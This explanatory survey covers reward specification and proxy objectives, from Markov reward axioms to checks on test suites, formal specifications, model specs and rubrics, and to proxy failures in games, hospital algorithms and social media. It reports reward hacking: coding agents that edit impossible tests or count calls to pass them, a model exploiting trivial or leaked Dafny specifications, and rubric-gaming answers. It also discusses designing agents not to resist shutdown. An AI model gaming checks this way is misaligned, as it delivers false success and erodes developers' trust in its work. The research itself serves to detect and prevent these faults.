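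The term u(t) depends only on the current step, so it is a Markov reward, and γ(t) is a discount factor that can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with such a discount factor expresses the designer's preferences if and only if those preferences obey all five axioms. They also give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward.

The two-answer example breaks the fifth axiom. The designer wants the second answer to differ from the first, so the preference between A and B reverses depending on which was given first. Multiplying a difference by γ(t) can shrink it but never reverse it. Storing the first answer in the state solves the problem because "B after A" and "B after B" then count as different steps.

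### Using the axioms as a checklist

A designer can turn the axioms into questions for whoever wants the system, before building anything:

- Are there two outcomes you can't compare, even after a small improvement to one of them?
- Do your preferences ever go round in a circle?
- Would adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options change your choice?
- Is anything so bad that you would accept no risk of it, however small?
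- Does what has already happened change which future you want?

A "yes" suggests that no Markov reward expresses the goal, and suggests what to change. For example, if only the last answer is "yes", the designer can add the relevant part of the past to the state.

Asking a few questions can reveal a broken axiom, but it can't show that a goal obeys all five, because there are infinitely many lotteries to compare. If the goal is informal, the designer also has to decide whether an answer that breaks an axiom reflects the goal or a mistake. In the Allais paradox, many people's choices between gambles break independence, and researchers disagree about whether those people are irrational. Bowling and colleagues reply that irrational behaviour doesn't show that people's goals are irrational. Even consistent answers don't help if the designer's description of the outcomes leaves out something the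 person cares about.

Violating an axiom can also be harmless, since the violation may involve histories that never occur in the system's environment. Skalse and Abate consider the axioms difficult to use in practice, so they derive direct tests for three common kinds of goal: those that involve risk, several aims, or what an agent is able to do.

### Avoiding risk

Suppose a designer wants an agent to earn money but avoid large gambles, so has it maximise the expected square root of its total earnings. The square root grows more slowly as earnings rise, so large wins get less weight. The agent can take either 5 for certain or an even chance of 11 or nothing.

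| Already earned | Value of taking 5 | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | ½√11 ≈ 1.66 |
| 20 | √25 = 5 | ½(√31 + √20) ≈ 5.02 |

The agent should take the 5 if it has earned nothing and gamble if it has already earned 20. If the state doesn't include past earnings, a Markov reward can't require both choices. The goal is to maximise an expected value, so it satisfies the first four axioms, but it violates the fifth. Once the state includes the running total, a reward equal to the increase in the square root of that total expresses the goal.

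Skalse and Abate prove a general version. Suppose two Markov rewards have the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all conceivable endless trajectories in the same order. Their returns G₁ and G₂ must then satisfy

$$G_2 = b\,G_1 + a, \qquad b > 0.$$

A designer can therefore scale or shift the return, but can't replace it with its square root, its logarithm or any of the other functions economists use to model risk aversion.

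For example, suppose three kinds of step have rewards of 0, 0.625 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.5. An agent that gets 1 on the first and third steps and 0 on all others has a return of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. An agent that gets 0.625 on every step has the same return, 0.625 × 2. Any other reward that ranks trajectories identically must also make these two tie, so its middle value must lie 62.5% of the way from its lowest to its highest. When the discount factor is at least 0.5, some pattern of high and low rewards matches each middle value in this way. The ranking therefore fixes the relative distances between all rewards, and only their scale and starting point can vary.

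The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories. If an environment has only one path to each state, the state determines how much reward the agent has accumulated, and other transformations become possible. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the resulting reward might fail in other environments.

Requiring a fixed discount factor also excludes some goals. Let G be an undiscounted total of non-negative rewards, and suppose the designer wants to maximise the expected value of 1 − e^(−αG), where α > 0 sets how cautious the agent is. Adding a step with reward r multiplies all later differences in value by e^(−αr), so the goal obeys the fifth axiom with γ(t) = e^(−αr). A Markov reward can therefore express this kind of caution if the discount factor may vary. This works because, under this function, rewards already received never change which gamble is better.

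### Balancing several aims

Suppose a system sends medical supplies to one of two clinics, and the designer ranks policies by the smaller of the two clinics' expected supplies. Sending everything to the first clinic gives supplies of 10 and 0, and sending everything to the second gives 0 and 10. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives each clinic 5 on average, so the designer prefers it to either alternative. But under any scalar reward for this choice, the coin toss's expected reward is exactly halfway between those of the other two policies, so it can't be higher than both.

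Skalse and Abate prove that when a goal involves several separate rewards, a single scalar Markov reward can rank all policies as the goal requires only if a weighted sum of those rewards can. This is because every expected return is a sum of rewards multiplied by discounted visits. If the designer's ranking depends only on the separate returns, any single return that reproduces it must be a weighted sum of them.

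Apart from trivial cases, this excludes four natural goals:

- do as well as possible on the worst-served aim
- meet as many targets as possible
- maximise one aim while keeping another above a minimum
- give one aim strict priority over another.

The theorem concerns the complete ranking of policies, but a designer can still make any single deterministic policy optimal. For the full goal, Skalse and Abate suggest training directly on a smooth function of the separate returns instead of first combining them into one reward.

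### What an agent is able to do

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. For example, "Always be able to return to your starting point" doesn't require a robot to ever go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks "modal". Scalar rewards can't express them, and neither can linear temporal logic, because its formulas describe only what actually happens.

Suppose a cleaning robot can go out onto a balcony. In one house the door locks behind it, so going out breaks the instruction, and in another house the door stays open. A penalty for being on the balcony is right in the first house and wrong in the second. Skalse and Abate write the reward for a modal task as

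$$R^{\Diamond}(s, a, T),$$

where T is the environment's transition function. For any single environment, the designer can insert the known T and get an ordinary reward. But no single ordinary reward expresses the task in every environment, except in trivial cases where T changes the modal reward only in ways that don't matter, such as its scale. The designer would have to find out which doors lock before writing the reward, whereas one reason to use reinforcement learning is to let the agent discover such things itself.

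These tasks can be useful for safety. An agent that has learned only to avoid unsafe states may pass very close to them, which is dangerous if its training simulator understates the risk. Telling it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for error. Skalse and Abate outline, but do not test, an algorithm in which the agent separately learns how easily it could reach certain states and uses these estimates to calculate its reward.

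### Putting safety strictly first

Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences obeying the three von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms other than continuity correspond to a list of utilities in order of priority, like the ranked rewards described earlier. Such preferences are called lexicographic.

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if the designer would accept no risk of a certain kind of disaster and has continuous preferences between safe outcomes. A safe outcome o has utility (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary utility function, and the disaster has utility (−1, 0). The first number in a lottery's expected utility is then minus the probability of disaster. If two lotteries are equally safe, the designer prefers the one with the larger second number.

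They extend this to decisions over time by assuming that past events don't change preferences between futures. They prove that, with suitable discounting, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state and depends only on the current state. Goals with limits on averages don't have this guarantee. The best policy for such a goal may require random actions and may depend on where the agent starts.

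But strict priority is often too restrictive. If a parked car is perfectly safe and every journey carries some risk of a fatal crash, a car with these preferences will never drive. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences suit only goals the designer would never trade off, which may be uncommon.

### Outcomes that can't be compared

Of the axioms, completeness is the one philosophers have the most direct reason to doubt. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may have no common measure, such as justice and happiness. They point out that a designer who uses a reward must assume that all such comparisons have an answer.

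Being unable to rank two options is different from finding them equally good. Suppose a city can't say whether a fairer transport plan is better than one that makes people happier. If it found the plans equally good, a slight improvement to the second would make the city prefer it. If the city still can't decide after the improvement, no single utility function can represent its preferences, because both versions of the second plan would need the same utility as the fairer plan, even though the improved version must have a higher utility than the original.

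The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed deliberately training agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they don't resist being shut down. The agent would have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it might prefer earning two coins in one day to earning one coin in one day, while having no preference between either of these and earning one coin over two days. Thornley argues that such an agent would not give up anything to delay or hasten its shutdown. His argument needs a further assumption about how the agent acts when it has no preference.

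Thornley and colleagues also proposed a way to train this behaviour. The agent goes through a series of short episodes and gets a smaller reward for trajectory lengths it has already chosen often, which encourages it to vary the length at random. The training signal is still a single number, but it depends on earlier episodes.

### Comparing 17 ways to state a goal

In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 methods for stating a goal. They counted one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They considered only policies that depend only on the current state, and proved whether this relation holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of methods. Five of the methods can each express some ranking that none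 of the other four can.

| Method | How it scores a policy | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, with some memory | A tiny change in the policy can't cause a jump in its score |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability of satisfying a formula | Each trajectory counts only as a success or a failure |
| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step | Differences that affect only the early steps don't count |
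| Regularised reward | Discounted reward plus a term for how the agent spreads its choices | It can't express the exclusive-or task |
| Function of expected return | Any function applied to the expected discounted return | Policies with equal expected returns always tie |

The last method can express goals such as "succeed at least half the time, and any higher rate is equally good". Scoring individual trajectories and averaging the scores can't do this, because if success scores higher than failure, a higher success rate always raises the average.

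Ranking every policy directly can express any goal by definition. But the ranking may put one policy out of 10¹² at the top and tie all the others, and then testing one of the others gives no clue about where to find the best. Ordinary algorithms avoid this search because a Markov reward lets them evaluate the future separately from the past, using u(t · A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). The fifth axiom therefore excludes some goals but makes the rest much easier to optimise.

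Some slightly less expressive methods are also impractical. One combines many separate returns, and can need a reward function for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full expressiveness. With 20 states and 4 actions, that is 1,600 reward functions. Subramani and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that none of the methods at the top of their ranking is practical to optimise in general.

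They also question how much designers need the extra expressive power. In an environment with finitely many trajectories, if a goal depends only on how likely each trajectory is and obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a designer can express it by giving each trajectory a score. More expressive methods are useful only to someone who thinks it can be reasonable to break those axioms, as the designer of the taxi with an energy limit might.

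### Goals as a language

Abel and Ho compare ways of stating goals to languages, with rewards as the grammar and preferences over behaviour as the meaning. Two different rewards can have the same meaning, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. For example, potential-based shaping changes the reward but not the optimal policies.

The comparison also helps explain why it is better to combine goals than behaviours. Suppose a rat has learned one path that collects a small blue piece of cheese on the way to a large piece, and another that collects a small pink piece first. Averaging the two paths might take the rat straight to the large piece, missing both small ones. If it combines the goals first and then plans a route, it can collect all three.

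Even when two goals have the same meaning, one can be easier to act on. Abel and Ho give the example of "eat out less" and "cook at home more". The second is a better starting point for a plan, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. A designer therefore has to consider how easily a system can plan with a stated goal, as well as whether the chosen language can express it.

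## Automated checks on test suites and written rules, from 2025

Most designers state their goals in ordinary language, which a computer can't use directly to score a program. Developers of coding agents, language models that write and run code on their own, therefore usually pair each written task description with a suite of tests. Running the tests takes little compute and gives a clear pass or fail, so the tests become the training signal, though the description remains the best record of the intended objective.

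Write P_D for the programs that do what the description asks and P_T for the programs that pass the tests. A leaky suite accepts some programs outside P_D. A *conflicted task* has a worse fault:

$$P_D \cap P_T = \varnothing$$

When the tests contradict the description, no program can satisfy both. Any program that passes the tests is therefore wrong, and training can reward only wrong programs. Together, the description and the tests are like an unrealizable specification, even if each can be satisfied on its own. The objective can still be expressed, because a suitable test suite usually exists, and the developer may only have to correct one test.

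### Tasks an agent can pass only by cheating

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created conflicted tasks to see what agents do with them. They started with SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, and LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. A language model then altered the tests by either changing one expected value, so that f(2), for example, had to equal 5 instead of 4, or adding the wrong value alongside the right one, so that f(2) had to equal both. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept an altered suite only if the original, correct fix failed it.

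GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one changed value, although it was told to stop and report faulty tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with the same kind of change, it passed only 2.9%. It also passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. An agent can pass contradictory tests by editing them, or by writing a function that counts its calls and returns 4 the first time and 5 the second.

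GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9% when it had an explicit option to hand the task to a human. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, so a developer can't rely on agents to report broken tasks.

### Proving that a task is broken

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for the conflict before any agent attempts the task. Their system uses three agents and Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of their examples comes from Django, a web framework whose date formatter should print every year with four digits. The altered test expects "001" for the year 1 instead of "0001". The check has four steps:

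1. The first agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a Lean function. Here, the function adds zeros to the left of the year until it has four digits. If the agent could see the tests, it might copy the error into its specification.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging them. It records that the year 1 should produce "001".
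3. A third agent connects the two translations. It works out which input corresponds to each test, runs the function from step 1 on that input, and compares the output with the expected value. If the function can't represent the tested situation, the agent marks the test as unsupported.
4. Lean checks a proof that every test has a counterpart in the specification and that at least one test fails. Here, "0001" is not "001", so the proof succeeds.

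The result is a certificate that no program f satisfies both translations:

$$\neg\,\exists f\;\big(\text{Spec}(f) \wedge \text{Test}(f)\big)$$

Anyone can recheck the certificate without trusting the models that produced it. The proof is easy because Lean only runs the function and compares values, but writing the function can be much harder. For another Django task, the function was a 192-line program that reads dates in three formats.

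The system can also return "inconclusive", which is sometimes correct. In one task, the bug report concerned the dimensions of stacked matrices, but the altered test checked a matrix multiplication that the report never mentioned. The specification described only dimensions, so the third agent had nothing to compare the test against.

### How many conflicts the check finds

Biyani and Dvijotham tested the system on 349 SWE-bench tasks, each with one test value altered. They compared it with a judge, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that inspected the code and tests. The judge's verdict was the majority result of five attempts. The last column shows how often each method reported a conflict in the unaltered tasks.

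| Method and model | Detected | Certified in Lean | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | none | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

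With Sol, the judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard, but it wrongly cleared 39.8% of all conflicts, compared with 8.1% for SpecGuard. The judge never answered "inconclusive", so it cleared every conflict it failed to find, whereas SpecGuard marked most of the ones it failed to find as inconclusive. A developer who holds back the tasks SpecGuard marks inconclusive, as well as those it flags, would catch about 92% of conflicts but would also hold back about 24% of sound tasks.

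False alarms matter more when conflicts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are conflicted. At the rates for Sol, SpecGuard would flag about 29 of them along with 57 sound tasks, and the judge would flag about 30 along with 22 sound tasks. SpecGuard has the advantage that most of its conflict verdicts come with a certificate a reviewer can inspect. It also cost less, at $0.26 per task compared with $0.84 for the judge's five attempts.

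The benchmark's labels are also debatable. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test checks behaviour the description never specifies. A program could follow the description and still pass, so strictly speaking these tasks contain no conflict. Sol reported a conflict in about 40% of its runs on them, and the evaluation counted those verdicts as correct.

Of 99 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined, 69% arose when the third agent matched the two translations, 20% in the specification, 8% in the translation of the tests and none in Lean. When the second agent saw both the original and the altered tests, the share that Sol certified rose from 51.1% to 67.0%, because the difference showed which value was in dispute. Someone reviewing a proposed change to existing tests has both versions, but a developer who has only a broken suite does not.

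Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 conflicts that had occurred naturally in GitHub projects. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine of them, eight with a Lean certificate. It wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other twelve. The researchers found these cases by searching for phrases such as "wrong assertion", so people had already noticed the errors. Conflicts that nobody has noticed may be harder to detect.

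### Why the proof doesn't cover the intent

Lean proves that the two translations clash, but this shows a conflict in the original task only if both translations are faithful and the third agent has matched them correctly. One expert reviewed 60 certificates and judged 52 to be faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. The 52 included all 30 certificates from the two Claude models and 22 of the 30 from Sol and Kimi K3.

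A certificate can reach the right verdict without using the test. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the altered test required an error when saving a figure, but according to the bug report, saving should have succeeded. The third agent's code always returned "fail" without comparing the actual result with the expected one, so Lean would have accepted the same proof for any expected result. A developer could detect this form of vacuity by changing the expected result and checking whether the proof still works.

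Even a faithful certificate doesn't show whether the description or the test is wrong. SpecGuard assumes that the description is right, so it can't detect a description that misstates what the designer wanted. A verdict of "no conflict" also doesn't prove that a suitable program exists.

Comparing two formal versions of a requirement has the same limit. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generated Lean specifications for 3,037 programming problems. Each has one statement of what counts as a correct output and another that a computer can run on test cases. Attempts to prove that the two agree exposed errors in 31 problems that had passed all the tests and satisfied model judges. But when experts reviewed 300 problems, they found nine errors that a proof of agreement can't reveal, because both statements contained the same misunderstanding.

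### Specifications that are too easy to satisfy

A specification can also be consistent with the description but require too little. This matters when developers use a formal specification instead of tests as the training signal. The verifier for Dafny, a programming language designed for formal verification, tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every input. A program that passes is more trustworthy only if the specification captures the task.

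Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small model to write Dafny programs and rewarded it mainly when the verifier accepted them. Its average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read some of the programs and found that the model was exploiting two faults in the specifications:

- *Trivial specifications* accept almost anything. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0.
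- *Leaked specifications* contain the answer. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the correct area, and the model simply called it.

The verifier correctly accepted both programs. To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each task's difficulty, how faithful its specification was and how much of the solution it leaked. Filtering on these ratings cut a larger collection from 2,334 tasks to 1,149. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the source used in the first run remained.

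In a new run on the filtered tasks, the best average reward on unseen tasks was 0.247, and it fell to 0.097 by the end. The new run also drew on other sources and used a different output format, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't cleanly measure how much the model had been cheating. Tan had also examined the model's outputs in detail on only five tasks.

Developers can detect trivial specifications without asking a model to judge them. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how many wrong answers a specification rejects. They run an existing program on an input, replace its output with a wrong one, and check whether the specification rules out the result. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the specification correctly rejects 3 but accepts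 14 and 100. Adding the requirement that the result be in the list rules out both.

Huang and colleagues use this measure to train models that write specifications for existing programs. A specification that is always true passes the verifier but rules out no outputs, so they give it no reward. For other specifications, up to half of the reward depends on the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. For their largest model, this share rose from 18% to 24% on programs from a separate benchmark. When they removed the reward for passing the verifier in an experiment with a smaller model, the specifications rejected more wrong outputs, but fewer specifications were provably true of the program.

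This test would expose the cowbell specification, which accepts every wrong answer that isn't negative, but not the farm specification, which rejects every wrong answer because it contains the right answer. The test also treats the existing program as correct, so a specification that exactly describes a bug in that program gets a perfect score.

### Contradictions in written rules

Developers also train chatbots on long documents of rules and principles, often called model specifications or constitutions. Other language models may use these documents to judge responses, which turns the text into a training signal. Lean can't check such a document, and two sensible principles may conflict only in situations its writers didn't consider.

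Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for these situations by looking for requests on which models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that set the two values against each other, plus two versions that leaned towards one side. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 requests.

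Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A language model then scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. The disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the twelve scores for one value or the other, whichever is larger. For example, if six answers score 1 and six score 5 on the value with the larger spread, the disagreement is 2. Zhang and colleagues counted a disagreement of 1.5 or more as high, and found more than 70,000 requests with substantial disagreement across most of the models.

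They then tested whether disagreement indicates faults in the rules, using OpenAI's published specification and five OpenAI models. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. One of the three, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five tested, so it judged its own answers. All five models' answers failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

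If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. In some of these cases, the specification required models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid helping with anything dangerous. When a request could come from a researcher or a criminal, the model breaks one rule by answering and another by refusing. This resembles an unrealizable specification, but the evidence is weaker because five failed answers don't prove that a sixth would fail.

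The method also finds gaps, where very different answers all pass. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused. Some suggested safe alternatives and others offered none, but the judges found all the refusals equally compliant. A training signal based only on compliance would not reward the more helpful refusals more than the others.

Disagreement between the judges can point to ambiguous wording. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because everything in it was true, while another rejected it as inaccurate because it left out established science. Across 5,000 answers, each pair of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

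This moderate agreement also makes the main result less certain. Among requests at the highest level of disagreement, all five answers failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Requests that divide models may also be harder to judge, even when the rules are clear. The researchers examined individual examples but did not measure how many of the flagged requests expose a real fault in the document.

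The search can also miss a conflict when all the models behave alike. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues point to rules that no topic is off limits and that models should present any viewpoint. The test also needs models already trained on the rules or on similar ones, so developers can use it to improve the document before the next round of training, but they can't use it to check the first version of a new set of rules as directly.

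### Checking grading rubrics

Rubrics, which fall between test suites and general rulebooks, are lists of criteria for judging answers to one prompt. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted by importance. Developers increasingly have language models write the rubrics too, which introduces new errors. For example, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes "phantom criteria", which are requirements not stated in the task.

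A missing criterion can be just as harmful. A rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia would get full marks. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such answers before training. One agent writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that it has a serious defect, and a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing agent approves the change. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

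The resulting rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt. When the agent was asked to imagine flaws without writing out the bad answers, the figure was 71.7%. However, one model plays all of these roles, so a defect that it doesn't recognise will probably remain after every round.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) add evidence from real answers. They collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model and remove any criterion that the weaker model's answers meet noticeably more often. This assumes the stronger model's answers are better on whatever the criterion measures. If the stronger model tends to pad its answers, the rule could delete a good criterion for conciseness.

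In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify what is wrong with a rubric. They damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, for instance by deleting criteria or making them vague. A simple classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric correctly identified which of eight faults it had 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model that was given the rubric to read. But the classifier used the change in each measurement from the undamaged version. A developer wouldn't have this information, and the language model wasn't given it.

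Their other main finding doesn't require an undamaged version. In 10 of 48 expert rubrics, the most heavily weighted criteria tended to be the less essential ones, so an answer could fail on what mattered most and still score well. A language model playing five expert roles judged what was essential, so a developer should treat this result as a reason to check the weights with real experts.

The closest equivalent of a conflicted task for rubrics is in *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which has 169 tasks that ask for a definite conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence includes no trials of prevention. One criterion in a model-written rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%, though a lack of trials doesn't show that the drug never works. An answer written to exploit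 the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no such probability scored 36.

Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Depending on the model, a dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of tasks. These rates depend heavily on which system judges whether an answer is dishonest. On 45 of the hardest tasks, the researchers kept one model's rubrics, the answers and the scores fixed and changed only that system. The measured failure rates with three versions were 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6%.

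## Cases in which a proxy replaced the intended goal

Designers can look for faults in a reward or test suite before a system exploits them. In several well-known cases, nobody checked for the relevant fault, and people found out only later that a proxy had replaced the intended objective.

### A boat that never finished the race

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and doesn't directly reward progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

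The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players. Suppose the course has 60 targets worth one point each. A boat that completes the course earns at most 60 points, while a boat that circles the lagoon and hits three targets per lap passes that total on its 21st lap.

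This objective was easy to express as a discounted reward for crossing the finish line, with a bonus for coming first. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. Researchers had known since 1999 how to test whether shaping is safe: a loop back to the same state should earn zero shaping reward in total. A lap of the lagoon earns three points. Anyone who knew that the targets reappeared could have used this test to find the problem before training.

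### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

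The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without information about race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. Someone who needs treatment but doesn't get it has low costs, so the algorithm gives that person a low score.

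A simulation measured the effect by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary accuracy check would not have found this problem. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The fault was in the label, the quantity the algorithm learned to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in their labels. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

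| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

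If costs are the only label, no loss function can express the objective, because two groups with equal costs but unequal needs get the same best prediction. But the insurance claims also contained diagnoses, so the manufacturer could have chosen a better label from data it already had. That label would still be a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. The hospital ultimately wants to know how much the programme would help each patient, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

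A designer could have found the main problem before training by comparing the costs of equally sick Black and White patients. Researchers had known for at least two decades that these costs differed. Instead, outsiders with unusually good access to the data noticed the problem when the algorithm was already in wide use. The doctors who reviewed the algorithm's recommendations had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

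### Engagement in place of what users value

A social media platform may want to show people posts they value, but it needs a way to choose the next post. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a high-level goal such as keeping users entertained can't determine that choice. Platforms therefore rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent.

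Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that only wants to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement. After each item, the user wants to continue with probability q, and otherwise has had enough. But each item also has a probability p of being so tempting that the user moves on to the next one automatically, even after having had enough. The average session then contains

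$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

items. The first term counts the items the user wanted, and the second counts those consumed on impulse. Suppose each wanted item is worth 6 to the user, impulse items are worth nothing, and every item takes up time worth 1.

| q | p | Wanted items | Impulse items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 49 |
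| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1 |

Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. Any reward based only on session length therefore has the same distribution for both users, so within this model the signal can't express the objective. The signal can also mislead the platform. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.92 for the second user, the average session grows to 13.5 items but its value falls to −1.5. A user who foresees this will stop visiting, so engagement can climb steadily and then collapse.

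Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap between engagement and what users wanted to see on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

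Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the ranking was succeeding by Twitter's measure.

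Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's own answers. This reduced anger and hostility, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. What people say they want may therefore be an imperfect proxy too. The re-ranking used only about 20 tweets per user, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

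In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap after Twitter became X. They compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

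Likes and reposts matched users' values for both Democrats and Republicans, but Democrats' replies correlated slightly negatively with their values, probably because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop, in which arguing with a post brings more posts like it, but they haven't tested this causally.

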